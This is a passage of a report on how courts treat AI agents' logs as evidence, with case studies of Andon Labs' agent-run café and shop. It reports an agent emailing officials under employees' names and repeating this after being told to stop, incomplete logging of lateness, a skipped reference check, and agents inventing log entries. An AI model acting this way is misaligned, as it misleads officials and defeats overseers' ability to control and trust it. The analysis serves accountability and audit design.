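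An operator that runs its own agent should take particular care to record who corrected each problem, when they did it and how they checked that the correction worked. Greater Sudbury could rely on having told Interpaving about problems with the fencing because Interpaving had taken responsibility for safety on the site. An operator running its own agent usually has nobody else to pass that responsibility to.

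## How a court receives a log made by a machine

Even an operator with good records must persuade a court to accept them. The court must decide whether the law lets it consider the log (admissibility), whether the log is what the operator says it is (authenticity), and how much it proves (weight). The English caterer's log, which stops at ten past one and resumes just before five, could be admissible and authentic but still prove almost nothing about the hours in between.

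In a jury trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may see, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. Magistrates, who hear many of the prosecutions discussed here, decide both. The caterer would normally call a witness to produce the log, preferably somebody who can explain how the harness recorded the entries and which people could change them. The formal requirements in England are light, since section 133 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 allows a party to prove a document with a copy authenticated in any way the court approves. But if the prosecutor suggests that somebody edited the file, the witness will need firmer evidence, such as a copy that another company has held since that night.

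### What English law makes of the entries

The rule against hearsay restricts the use of an out-of-court statement to prove the facts it states, mainly because the court cannot question the person who made it. The 2003 Act, which applies in England and Wales, defines a statement as a representation made by a person. Much of what a machine records therefore falls outside the rule.

The law would treat each of these entries in the caterer's log differently: a driver's typed entry for the chicken's arrival at 6:10, probe 4's reading of 3.8°C at 1:00 a.m., and the software's marking of that reading as within the limit.

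If the driver doesn't testify, the typed entry is hearsay, but section 117 of the Act can admit it as a business document. Somebody must have created or received the document in the course of business, and so must anyone who passed the information along have received it. The driver must have had personal knowledge of the delivery, or it must be reasonable to suppose so. If the document was prepared for a criminal investigation or prosecution, the caterer would usually also have to show that the driver was unavailable or could not reasonably be expected to remember the delivery. A log written during the night is therefore easier to use than a reconstruction prepared after the council began asking questions.

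The probe's reading is not hearsay, because no person stated it. In *R v Spiby* (1990), the Court of Appeal admitted printouts from a machine that automatically logged hotel guests' telephone calls. The court treated the printouts as real evidence, a category that includes photographs and other physical traces.

The entry "within the limit" depends on a limit that a manager typed in. Section 129 applies when a machine makes a representation of fact whose accuracy depends on information a person supplied. The caterer must therefore prove that the limit was accurate, which it could do by producing the hazard analysis the manager took it from.

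An AI model makes section 129 harder to apply because people wrote most of its training text. If that text counts as information supplied "indirectly" by people, no operator could prove all of it accurate. A court would more likely limit the section to information specific to the case, such as the temperature limit, but Parliament wrote the section long before such models existed, and its wording does not settle the point.

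An agent's own summary of the night does not fit section 117 either, because that section requires a person with knowledge of the events, and the agent is not a person. The caterer would have to offer the summary as a machine's output and then persuade the court that it had some value as evidence.

### The presumption that computers work, and the Horizon cases

From the mid-1980s until 2000, anyone who offered a computer document in an English criminal case first had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement. Since 2000 the courts have instead presumed that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). If the other side can show that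 the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence has to prove that the software was working.

The presumption helped convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, showed shortfalls in their branches, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of theft after her lawyers tried to obtain more information about Horizon's faults, and she went to prison. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

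The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems it knew about. The presumption made that failure more damaging. As Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, evidence to rebut it is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system, and the accused did not have that access.

In the caterer's case, the accused owns the computer and the council is the outsider. The caterer could also rely on the presumption that the computer was working, since it is a general rule of evidence. But that presumption does not establish that a model's summary is true, because a model can produce a false sentence without malfunctioning. The gap in the log is also some evidence that the system was not working, which could shift the burden back to the caterer.

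Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, criticises the Law Commission for reasoning from simple devices such as breath-test machines. The criticism applies more strongly to an agent. A breath-test machine does one job and an engineer can check it against a known sample, whereas an agent handles situations nobody has tested.

### Where the English review stands

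The ministry's call for evidence ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It proposed to reform the rules for evidence generated by software, including AI, but not for evidence that a device merely captures or records. The reform would cover Horizon's accounts and exclude breathalyser readouts, photographs and messages between people.

That boundary would divide the entries in an agent's log. A probe reading looks like recorded evidence, and the agent's summary looks like generated evidence. An agent's message to a manager is harder to classify because only one of the parties is a person. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, suggested a finer scale in its response, from programs that follow fixed rules to AI systems that work by probability.

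The UK government worried that making prosecutors prove every device works would slow cases down. Campaigners in the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. The version they debated in February 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have required prosecutors to show that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable. The March version would have abolished the presumption. A court could then have admitted the caterer's log only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Because the wording was not limited to prosecutors, a reform prompted by wrongful convictions would also have made it harder for some defendants to use their own records.

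Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the Horizon victims, left a meeting with the minister believing she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. In the same debate, Lord Beamish thought the government had put its review in the "too hard to deal with" category. The ministry had promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", and the government that began the review ended in 2026. The timing of any new rule is uncertain. An operator setting up an agent now should keep evidence that its logging system worked, instead of relying on a presumption that may disappear before a case reaches court.

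### Canada's electronic-document rules

The Canada Evidence Act applies to prosecutions under federal law, such as those under the Fisheries Act. Provincial prosecutions follow provincial evidence legislation, and Ontario's has similar provisions.

Section 31.1 of the federal Act requires a party offering an electronic document to produce evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what the party says it is. This is a low threshold, and a statement from the engineer who extracted the log would often meet it. The party must also satisfy the best evidence rule, which traditionally called for the original of a document. For electronic documents, the usual way is to prove the integrity of the system that recorded or stored them. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, section 31.3 accepts any of the following as proof:

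- The computer was operating properly at all material times, or any fault did not affect the document, and there is no other reasonable ground to doubt the system.
- The party on the other side of the case recorded or stored the document.
- Somebody outside the case recorded or stored it in the ordinary course of business, and not under the control of the party offering it.

An operator that offers its own log as evidence has to show that its computer was working, but a prosecutor who seizes the same log can rely on the operator having stored it, without proving anything about the computer. Outside storage helps the operator if the company keeping the records is independent. A sensor company that keeps its own copy of every reading would probably count as independent, but a hosting company that stores and deletes files on the operator's instructions might not.

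The court can also hear evidence about standards for recording electronic documents, so an operator that followed a published logging standard should bring the standard and proof that it complied.

These provisions deal only with authenticity and best evidence. An operator can use section 30 to overcome the hearsay rule. It admits records made in the usual and ordinary course of business, but generally not records made for an investigation or in contemplation of a legal proceeding. The operator may not need section 30 for data that a system generates by itself. A Nova Scotia judge took that view in a civil case, *Saturley v. CIBC World Markets* (2012).

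Section 30 also lets a court infer that something did not happen if a business record does not mention it and one would reasonably expect the record to do so. A Canadian caterer whose log has no readings between ten past one and five therefore risks a finding that its agent made no checks during those hours.

### Business records and certified output in the United States

American federal courts admit a business record under Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence if somebody with knowledge of the event made the record, or supplied its contents, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way the business prepared it makes it untrustworthy.

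The Supreme Court applied an earlier version of this rule in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), after a railway tried to use an account of a crossing accident by its driver, who had since died. The Court refused to treat the account as a business record, because the railway's business was running trains and such reports were mainly useful in litigation. That reasoning does not exclude an agent's routine overnight readings, but it probably does exclude a report that the operator asks the agent to write after customers fall ill.

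In the United States, as in England, a statement is hearsay only if a person made it. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court admitted a satellite image on which Google Earth had automatically placed a marker and coordinates. The court held that these were not hearsay because the program, not a person, had generated them. It added that doubts about whether a machine works properly fall under the rules on authentication.

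Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) lets a party authenticate a machine's output without calling a witness. A qualified person certifies that the process or system produces an accurate result, and the party gives its opponent notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. Rule 902(14) does the same for copied data, typically by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. Matching hashes prove that the copy in court is the same as the file somebody copied, but not that the file was complete or true when the agent's harness wrote it.

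### The stalled rule on AI evidence

An expert witness who relies on AI has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, warned that a party might avoid those requirements by offering the AI's conclusion through an employee who merely pressed a button. A certificate under Rule 902(13) would establish the authenticity of the AI's output but not its reliability.

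The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to such evidence. An earlier text, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

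The committee's redraft of May 2026 refers to artificial intelligence and would require notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. Under the draft note, courts would consider whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have examined it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

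None of this is law. The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to put the redraft out for comment, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that its parent committee sent the proposal back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. The draft note is still a useful list of what a sceptical American judge might ask about an agent.

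The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes, or convincing fakes made with AI. A challenger would first have to produce evidence that the item was fabricated, and the party offering it would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But the draft also covers text, and a plausible set of overnight temperature readings is much easier to fake than a video.

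### Measurement, statement or opinion

A log can contain text that the model wrote about its own conduct, and it is unclear under the existing rules how a court should classify that text. The classification should depend on what the operator wants to prove with it.

A probe reading that the harness saved directly is a measurement. The court needs to know whether the probe was accurate and whether the harness recorded the reading correctly. If the harness saved only the model's account of the reading, the record is no longer a plain measurement, because the model can misreport the value.

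A tool call is closer to an order than to a statement of fact. The command "close valve 2" is neither true nor false, and it matters because the agent sent it. The log can prove that the agent gave the order and that the valve's controller replied "closed", but proving that the water stopped requires other evidence, such as a flow meter reading.

A written explanation is the most difficult kind of log entry for a court to assess. Suppose the agent writes, "I released tray 14 because the store stayed below 5°C all night and the chicken was safe." The claim about the temperature is factual, and the court can check it against the readings. The claim that the chicken was safe is an opinion, which a court would normally want from a food scientist. The word "because" introduces a claim about why the model released the tray, and nobody can cross-examine the model about it.

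The redrafted Rule 707 would apply only where a human witness giving the same evidence would have to satisfy the rule on experts, so it would cover the opinion on food safety. It might not cover the model's explanation of its own conduct, arguably the least dependable part of the sentence, because a person explaining their own decision usually gives ordinary factual evidence. A judge could still exclude the explanation or give it little weight.

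| Entry | What it resembles | What it can help to prove | What the operator should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe value saved by the harness | A measurement | The temperature at the probe | Calibration records, and evidence that the harness was working |
| Tool call and reply | An order and a receipt | What the agent requested and what came back | A separate measurement of the result |
| "The chicken was safe" | An expert's opinion | Very little by itself | Validation tests or a human expert |
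| "I released it because…" | A statement with no witness behind it | That the model wrote those words at that time | Entries that confirm each fact it mentions |
| Entry typed by a driver | A person's statement | What the driver saw or did | The driver's testimony, or proof that the entry is a business record |

An agent's statement can be useful evidence even if nobody relies on its truth. If the agent messaged the manager at midnight that probe 9 was reading 12°C, the message is evidence that the system sent a warning, whether or not the reading was accurate.

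An accurate log may also carry little weight if nobody can connect it to the decision in dispute. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The company had logs of the agents' tool calls but could not match them to the cases the agents had decided. Its internal audit helped reveal such failures, which attack tests had missed. A caterer would have the same problem if its log listed 1,440 temperatures and 60 released trays but not which tray was near which probe. Each release entry should include the tray's batch number and identify the temperature readings that supported the release.

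### Logs as evidence for the prosecution

A prosecutor can also obtain a log that an operator keeps for its defence. Under section 32 of the Food Safety Act 1990, an authorised officer who enters a food business in Great Britain may inspect its records, check the operation of any computer that holds them, and seize records that may be needed as evidence. The law protects lawyers' confidential advice, but an operator cannot extend that protection to a routine log by later sending it to a lawyer.

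In *R. v. Fitzpatrick* (1995), prosecutors wanted to use a British Columbia trawler captain's catch reports and fishing logs, which the law had required him to keep, to prove that he had exceeded his quota. The captain argued that this would force him to incriminate himself. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the argument, largely because he had chosen to enter a regulated industry where keeping such records was a known condition of taking part.

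A business can also find it difficult to disown its records. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), a civil case under the Clean Water Act, a refinery blamed some of its reported violations on sampling mistakes. The federal appeals court rejected this defense because the Act depends on accurate self-reporting. A court could respond similarly to an operator whose agent wrongly logged a spill if the operator reported the figure to the regulator without checking it.

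Recorded warnings are the most dangerous entries for an operator. If the log held three unanswered alarms from the same fridge, an English shop that blamed its supplier would find it very difficult to prove that it had no reason to suspect a problem, even if no one had read them. In Canada, the same alarms would undermine a claim of reasonable mistake. Such alarms can also increase the sentence. Under the English sentencing guideline for safety and food offences, ignoring concerns raised by employees or others is a sign of high culpability, and a court could easily take the same view of ignored alarms.

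### Whether this discourages record-keeping

Keen and colleagues advise businesses to keep thorough records, because evidence of care can matter as much as the care itself. They fear that hindsight in court encourages businesses to keep fewer records, so that they can say nobody had foreseen the danger.

The incentive to avoid keeping records is limited. It matters most to a business that could win without them because the hazard was too obscure for anyone to have reasonably foreseen. In most other cases, an accused business without records has little evidence to offer. Food rules and discharge permits also require many businesses to keep them.

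Keeping everything the model writes is harder to defend. An agent might speculate in its working notes, without any evidence, that the chicken "may be contaminated", and a prosecutor could read that line in court. An operator may reasonably decide to keep the readings, commands, replies and messages for years, and the model's rougher notes for a shorter time. It should make that decision in advance, write down the reasons, and suspend all deletion as soon as it learns of an incident. Someone who deletes the notes afterwards to keep them from investigators could commit a far more serious offence than selling the chicken. In the United States, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison.

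## Records in real operations: paper logs, sensors and AI-run businesses

An agent's log usually replaces a form that somebody filled in by hand, and many of those forms were unreliable. The Tesco manager in Northwich wrote that all the special offers were in order without looking at the washing powder, so a pensioner paid a shilling too much. False records have also hidden much more serious dangers.

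### False and missing entries on paper

In September 2005, cooked meat from John Tudor & Son, a butcher in Bridgend, caused an outbreak of E. coli O157 in South Wales. It made 157 people ill, most of them children, and killed a five-year-old boy, Mason Jones. The business had used the same vacuum-packing machine for raw and cooked meat. Its owner, William Tudor, pleaded guilty to food offences, and in 2007 a court sent him to prison for a year. A public inquiry chaired by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington reported in 2009 that Tudor had falsified records important to food safety and lied to inspectors.

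Tudor ran the checks, controlled the paperwork and stood to lose from an honest entry. An operator that owns the agent, the harness and the log is in much the same position, even if it is honest. Its log will be more convincing if a person or system outside the agent's control separately records the same events.

Southern Water, which treats sewage in south-east England, misled its regulators partly with true entries in its records. English water companies take many of the samples of their own treated waste water. In 2019 the water regulator, Ofwat, found that staff at some works had stopped the outflow, or taken waste water away in tankers, when a sample was due. The sampler then found nothing to collect and recorded no flow. Ofwat called these "artificial no-flow" events. The company agreed to pay £126 million, nearly all of it in rebates to customers.

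Inspecting the sampling sheets alone would not have exposed this, because each sheet was accurate. The evidence was in other records, such as flow meter readings and tanker journeys. An agent that controls the pumps and has the sampling timetable could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it, if its instructions reward passed samples. The operator should keep the timetable away from the agent and log the flow continuously, so that a reviewer can compare sampling days with other days.

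Figures for how often kitchen staff invent temperatures are scarce, but a medical study measured something similar. In *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries* (2002), Stone, Shiffman and colleagues asked 40 adults with chronic pain to fill in a paper diary three times a day for three weeks. A light sensor hidden in the diary's binder recorded when it was open. The patients' cards showed 90% of entries made on time, but the sensor records showed only 11%. On about a third of the days, patients never opened the binder, yet they handed in nearly all the entries due on those days. Another 40 patients used an electronic diary that prompted them and time-stamped their answers, and they made 94% of their entries on time.

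The patients were not employees, and nobody's safety depended on the diaries, so the 11% should not be applied to cooks. But the study shows that neat, timed entries are poor evidence of when somebody made them, and that people can keep a timed record well if the device prompts them and supplies the time itself.

Many businesses instead carry out too few checks or keep too few records. In spring 2008, Stockholm's food inspectors visited 228 restaurants to see whether their self-monitoring met the law. *Riktad tillsyn mot restauranger samt provtagning av dryckesanläggningar 2008* (Furuhagen, Langö and Wedin, 2008) reports that 35% failed and another 44% passed only with criticisms. These figures are old and measure inadequate self-monitoring, not dishonesty.

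An agent that logged every reading would keep better records than most of those restaurants. That would help its operator only a little in court, because widespread bad practice is a weak defense. Agents have also invented entries in controlled tests.

### What automatic monitoring catches

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published a test of fridges used in a public programme that provides free vaccines for children. Investigators measured the temperatures themselves for two weeks at 45 clinics and practices. At 76% of them, vaccines spent at least five hours in total outside the permitted range. Staff were supposed to write down the thermometer reading twice a day.

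The staff may still have written down true figures, because a fridge can be at the right temperature at nine in the morning and five in the afternoon and freeze its contents at night. Two accurate readings a day can therefore miss a great deal. The investigators chose providers in places that ordered the most vaccine, so the 76% is not a national rate.

Automatic records can also expose events that the business never reported. Sewage works in England measure the flow of treated water leaving the plant, and the daily pattern changes when untreated sewage escapes upstream. Hammond and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of untreated sewage discharges to watercourses using machine learning*, trained a program on days when two works had reported spills. They then applied it to 7,160 days with no reported spill, and it classified 926 as spill days.

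Those 926 days are leads for an investigator, not proven offences. The program could rank a spill day above an ordinary one more than 96% of the time, which is a good result, but it doesn't mean the program classified 96% of days correctly. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of ordinary days, about 350 of the 926 could be false alarms. Even so, the operator already held the flow data, and a prosecutor can run the same sort of analysis on an old log. An operator would do well to run it first and follow up what it finds.

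Sensors go wrong in several ways, and each leaves a different trace in the log:

- **Drift.** A sensor's readings gradually move away from the true value. The log looks perfectly normal, so only a comparison with something known can reveal the fault. Melting ice, for instance, should read 0°C.
- **Bad placement.** A probe beside the fan may read colder than the food near the door. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested vaccine fridges, found that a probe in open air reacts to each opening of the door, while one in a small bottle of glycol, a liquid that warms slowly, follows the vaccine's temperature much better. The record should therefore say where the probe was and whether it measured air or something closer to the food.
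- **Lost connection.** The steel walls of a cold room can block a wireless signal. Some sensors store their readings and send them later, while some displays simply go on showing the last value received.

A lost connection is especially risky when an agent reads the display. If the last value was 3.8°C, the agent may log 3.8°C every five minutes for hours and treat each entry as a new measurement. The harness should save both when the probe took each reading and when the reading arrived. It should also flag a value that never changes, because a working fridge warms and cools slightly as its compressor switches on and off.

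Attackers can also tamper with connected equipment. In October 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported that the Pentagon was investigating a suspected cyberattack behind freezer failures on military bases. An intruder who can switch off a freezer may also be able to alter its readings, so having at least one thermometer that isn't on the freezer's network is useful.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to find out how they fail. Its café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Baristas make the coffee, and Mona oversees nearly everything else, from hiring to stock, according to PBS's *The barista is human*.

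PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* recounts, from the company's own post of 4 May, that Mona began by reading the lease and listing tasks, including registering the food business. The Swedish food agency's guide, Livsmedelsverket's *Starta kafé* (2025), tells new cafés to register with the municipality and says this is usually quick. Registration proves that the authorities know the café exists, but it is hardly evidence that the food is safe.

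Mona applied through a police website for the permit that the outdoor tables needed. The application included a sketch of the street, which Mona had generated without ever seeing it. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. Willison (2026), in *5th May 2026*, quotes the company's description of the episode and objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. He thinks a person should approve any agent action that affects outsiders.

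His objection is ethical, but the approval would also be useful evidence. An official who receives a drawing will assume that somebody has looked at the place. If the log had to name a source, such as a photograph or a measurement, for each physical fact in an application, the entry for this sketch would have been blank, and the reviewer would have had a reason to stop it. The equivalent in a food business would be a floor plan showing a hand basin that nobody had installed.

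Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did so again under another employee's name.

The second email is worse for an operator because the company already knew about the problem from the first, and its only precaution appears to have been an instruction that the agent could ignore. The harness could have fixed the sender's name so that the model could not change it. The emails would also make poor evidence. Anyone reading the department's file would conclude that a named employee had made the application, and that employee might have to explain in court a message they had never seen.

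#### Good records of bad orders

In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a shelf visible to customers and called it the Hall of Shame.

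Even a complete and accurate log of the egg order, with the supplier, quantity, price and time, would not show whether the agent had compared the order with the kitchen's equipment. For a purchase that affects food safety, the operator needs a check record showing which facts the agent used and where they came from. The shelf was in some ways a better record of purchasing errors than the list of orders, because people who knew the kitchen had chosen what to put on it. A manager could get the same information, with dates, by asking staff to report each order that made no sense.

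The mistake over the eggs did little harm because the baristas noticed it. If an agent had arranged a delivery of raw chicken to the same kitchen, it would have made the same kind of mistake, and the operator's defence might have depended on whether staff had the authority to refuse the delivery.

#### Orders outside the context window

Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed this kind of mistake to the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, Petersson told the Associated Press, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) presents this explanation as speculation.

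Here, "forgets" means that the model did not receive the earlier orders when it produced the next one. The supplier would still have had its invoices, and the harness may well have had the orders too. If the log saves everything the model received before each decision, an engineer can check whether the previous nine orders were there and, if they were, rule out the context window as the cause.

Losing track in this way could be dangerous with food. Suppose an agent notes on Monday that a fridge door does not close properly. By Thursday the note has dropped out of the context window, so the agent treats a reading of 9°C as a first, isolated fault and waits for the next reading. The business still has the note on file. A prosecutor could use it much as they would use an unanswered alarm, and the model's inability to take in the whole file would sound like a reason not to have relied on the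 model.

An operator should therefore not leave the agent to decide when to consult old records. Whenever the model has to make a decision about a fridge or a product, the harness can fetch that item's recent history and include it in the model's input. The harness can also apply simple rules, such as blocking a third order to the same supplier in a day until a person approves it. The log should record what the harness fetched and anything it blocked.

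#### Inspections and responsibility for food poisoning

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the café has passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. The company does not appear to have published any food inspection results or the café's temperature and cleaning records, so it is unclear whether Mona has any part in the hygiene checks or the baristas do them all by hand.

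According to guidance from Livsmedelsverket (2025), it can be worthwhile for food inspectors to examine a business's internal checks and their results, including any documents. An important part of this is making sure that required procedures, such as HACCP and tracing systems, exist and that the business follows them. The guidance also gives training for new staff as an example of what a self-monitoring system may include. The operator of a café run by an agent could reasonably expect questions about how they tested the agent before letting it run the business.

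A researcher at KTH, Stockholm's technical university, asked who would be responsible if a customer got food poisoning. EU food law puts the main responsibility on the food business operator, the person or company that controls the business, which here would be the company behind the café. It is harder to say what that company could prove about the day. Mona's Slack messages to staff might show who received which instruction, but only the café's food records could show how warm the milk was.

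### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs gave another agent, Luna, $100,000, a corporate card and the task of opening a shop in San Francisco. Luna wrote an employee handbook that set a written warning for three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. In August 2026 the company announced that Luna had decided to fire the employee, apparently the first time an AI manager had done this to a human.

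People had a large part in the decision. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, and that Andon Labs had to prompt Luna to search for it and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna at first recommended only a warning and changed its recommendation after further prompting. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. They, not Luna, were the employee's legal employer.

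The handbook is a small example of a system that existed mainly on paper, like Syncrude's spacing for its bird cannons. A food business would have the same problem if its agent wrote an excellent cooling procedure in April and never retrieved it again. The business could produce the document, but the log would prove that nobody had applied it.

Luna's records of the lateness were also incomplete. According to the Japanese site TechFeed's summary of an article from The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The figure of 17 presumably came from another source, such as the employee's clock-in times. Anyone relying on Luna's entries alone would have known about only a third or so of the late arrivals. If three of the six recorded arrivals fell within 30 days, they should already have prompted a written warning, so fuller records alone would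 not have solved the problem.

Accounts conflict on whether the employee had received warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressively stronger warnings and arranged training over several months. TechFeed reports that a researcher had to tell Luna that written warnings already existed, while an earlier post by the company said that Luna and Mona gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The accounts may cover different periods, or humans may have given the warnings. An employment tribunal would want to see the letters themselves, with dates and proof of delivery, and a court hearing a food prosecution would want the same evidence of a warning to a supplier.

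Press accounts disagree even about which model Luna ran on. The Next Web reports Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed report Claude Opus 4.8. Luna may have changed models, or one account may be wrong. The choice of model could matter, because when Andon Labs later replayed the episode three times on each of seven models, four recommended dismissal every time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did.

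#### A check with no result

The search for a replacement employee is more relevant to food safety than the dismissal. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring an applicant about whom there were several concerns. When Andon Labs reminded them of the former employee's conduct, they asked for references first in 18 of the 21 runs. In the real case, Luna could not reach any of the applicant's referees but gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference, and the applicant did not get the job.

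Luna had identified a check, failed to complete it, and carried on. The mine in *Mossman* did much the same when its laboratory results stopped. In a kitchen, an agent might ask a supplier for a safety certificate, get no reply and place the order anyway. The log would show that the agent knew it needed the certificate. The harness should enforce the sort of condition that Andon Labs imposed, by blocking the order until the agent has the certificate.

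#### What people decided and what Luna decided

Soon after the shop opened, a commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for logs separating the decisions people made from those Luna made. Luna replied in a blog post, *On Running a Real Business*, which contained no log entries. Luna said it made most of its decisions without human input and mentioned orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that nobody had approved first.

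The post may be accurate, but a reader cannot check it. It also describes the shop when it was 13 days old, before the company prompted the dismissal. If each log entry had a field for the person who prompted or approved the action, the commenter's question would have a definite answer. An accused operator needs the same answer to prove that its own managers took care.

The shop could hardly function when Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that two doctors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something there in June, but the employee on duty had no authority to take any form of payment. A kitchen would have a similar problem if a cook saw that the agent was down but had no thermometer or form to use instead. A paper sheet kept for outages would fill the gap in the log, provided staff know they may use it and the business files it with the electronic records.

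### How far these two businesses can serve as evidence

Most of what is publicly known about the café and the shop comes from Andon Labs, which chooses the episodes it publishes. Its purpose is to find failures, so it has more reason to describe the mistake with the eggs than the hundreds of orders that went well. Without the total number of orders, nobody can calculate an error rate. The company also didn't run a similar café with a human manager for comparison, and many human managers also order too many supplies such as napkins.

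The café also makes too few sales to reveal much about rare dangers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten sales on most days. Suppose the café had made 2,000 sales and nobody had fallen ill. By the arithmetic used for the wax crayons, that would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with one sale in about 670 causing illness, which would be an alarming rate for any café. The calculation also assumes that a customer who fell ill would have told somebody, and many people with an upset stomach never do.

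The two businesses show that certain failures happen in real use. An agent has written a policy and then not applied it, sent official emails under other people's names, and skipped a check it had proposed itself. The press has reported these failures widely, so an operator that uses a similar agent can't easily argue that they were unforeseeable. The operator should add them to its list of hazards and test for them before the agent starts work.

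To learn whether an agent keeps better safety records than people do, a researcher could run several kitchens for some months, half with paper sheets and half with an agent, and hide independent loggers in all the fridges. The researcher could then count how many warm periods appeared in each set of records and how many entries had no matching logger measurement. The light sensor in the patients' diaries worked on the same principle, and loggers are cheap enough for a restaurant chain to run this test in its own branches.

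## Tests and proofs of what an agent's own log can establish

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the logs of agents that fix software. They kept a separate record of what each harness did, compared it with the harness's own log, and altered copies of the logs to see who would notice. The separate record is an example of a second writer, meaning a person or system outside the agent's control that records the same events.

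### How the study worked

The researchers set fourteen bug-fixing tasks. Eight recreated failures from real incidents using invented data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of programming problems. Five harnesses attempted each task twice, with a seven-minute limit per attempt. Three (aider, cline and opencode) are products for programmers, and two (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) are research tools. This produced 140 runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. They repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran three of the harnesses again with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which added 84 more.

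To make the altered copies, the team deleted an entry, changed one (for instance, by turning a failed test into a pass) or added one for something that never happened. Because obvious alterations would have made the test too easy, the team refined its method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, identified the altered one only 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified it 61% of the time on the same pairs.

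### Why a sealed log can still be false

The study also covered the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, the software from which developers build harnesses. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a log that the software could only add to, one of which included a checksum that the software calculated itself, and the other thirteen had nothing similar. An AI model read the code and had to quote the passages behind each verdict. A model from another company also found no framework that qualified. The source code of all sixteen is public, so the result may not hold for closed products.

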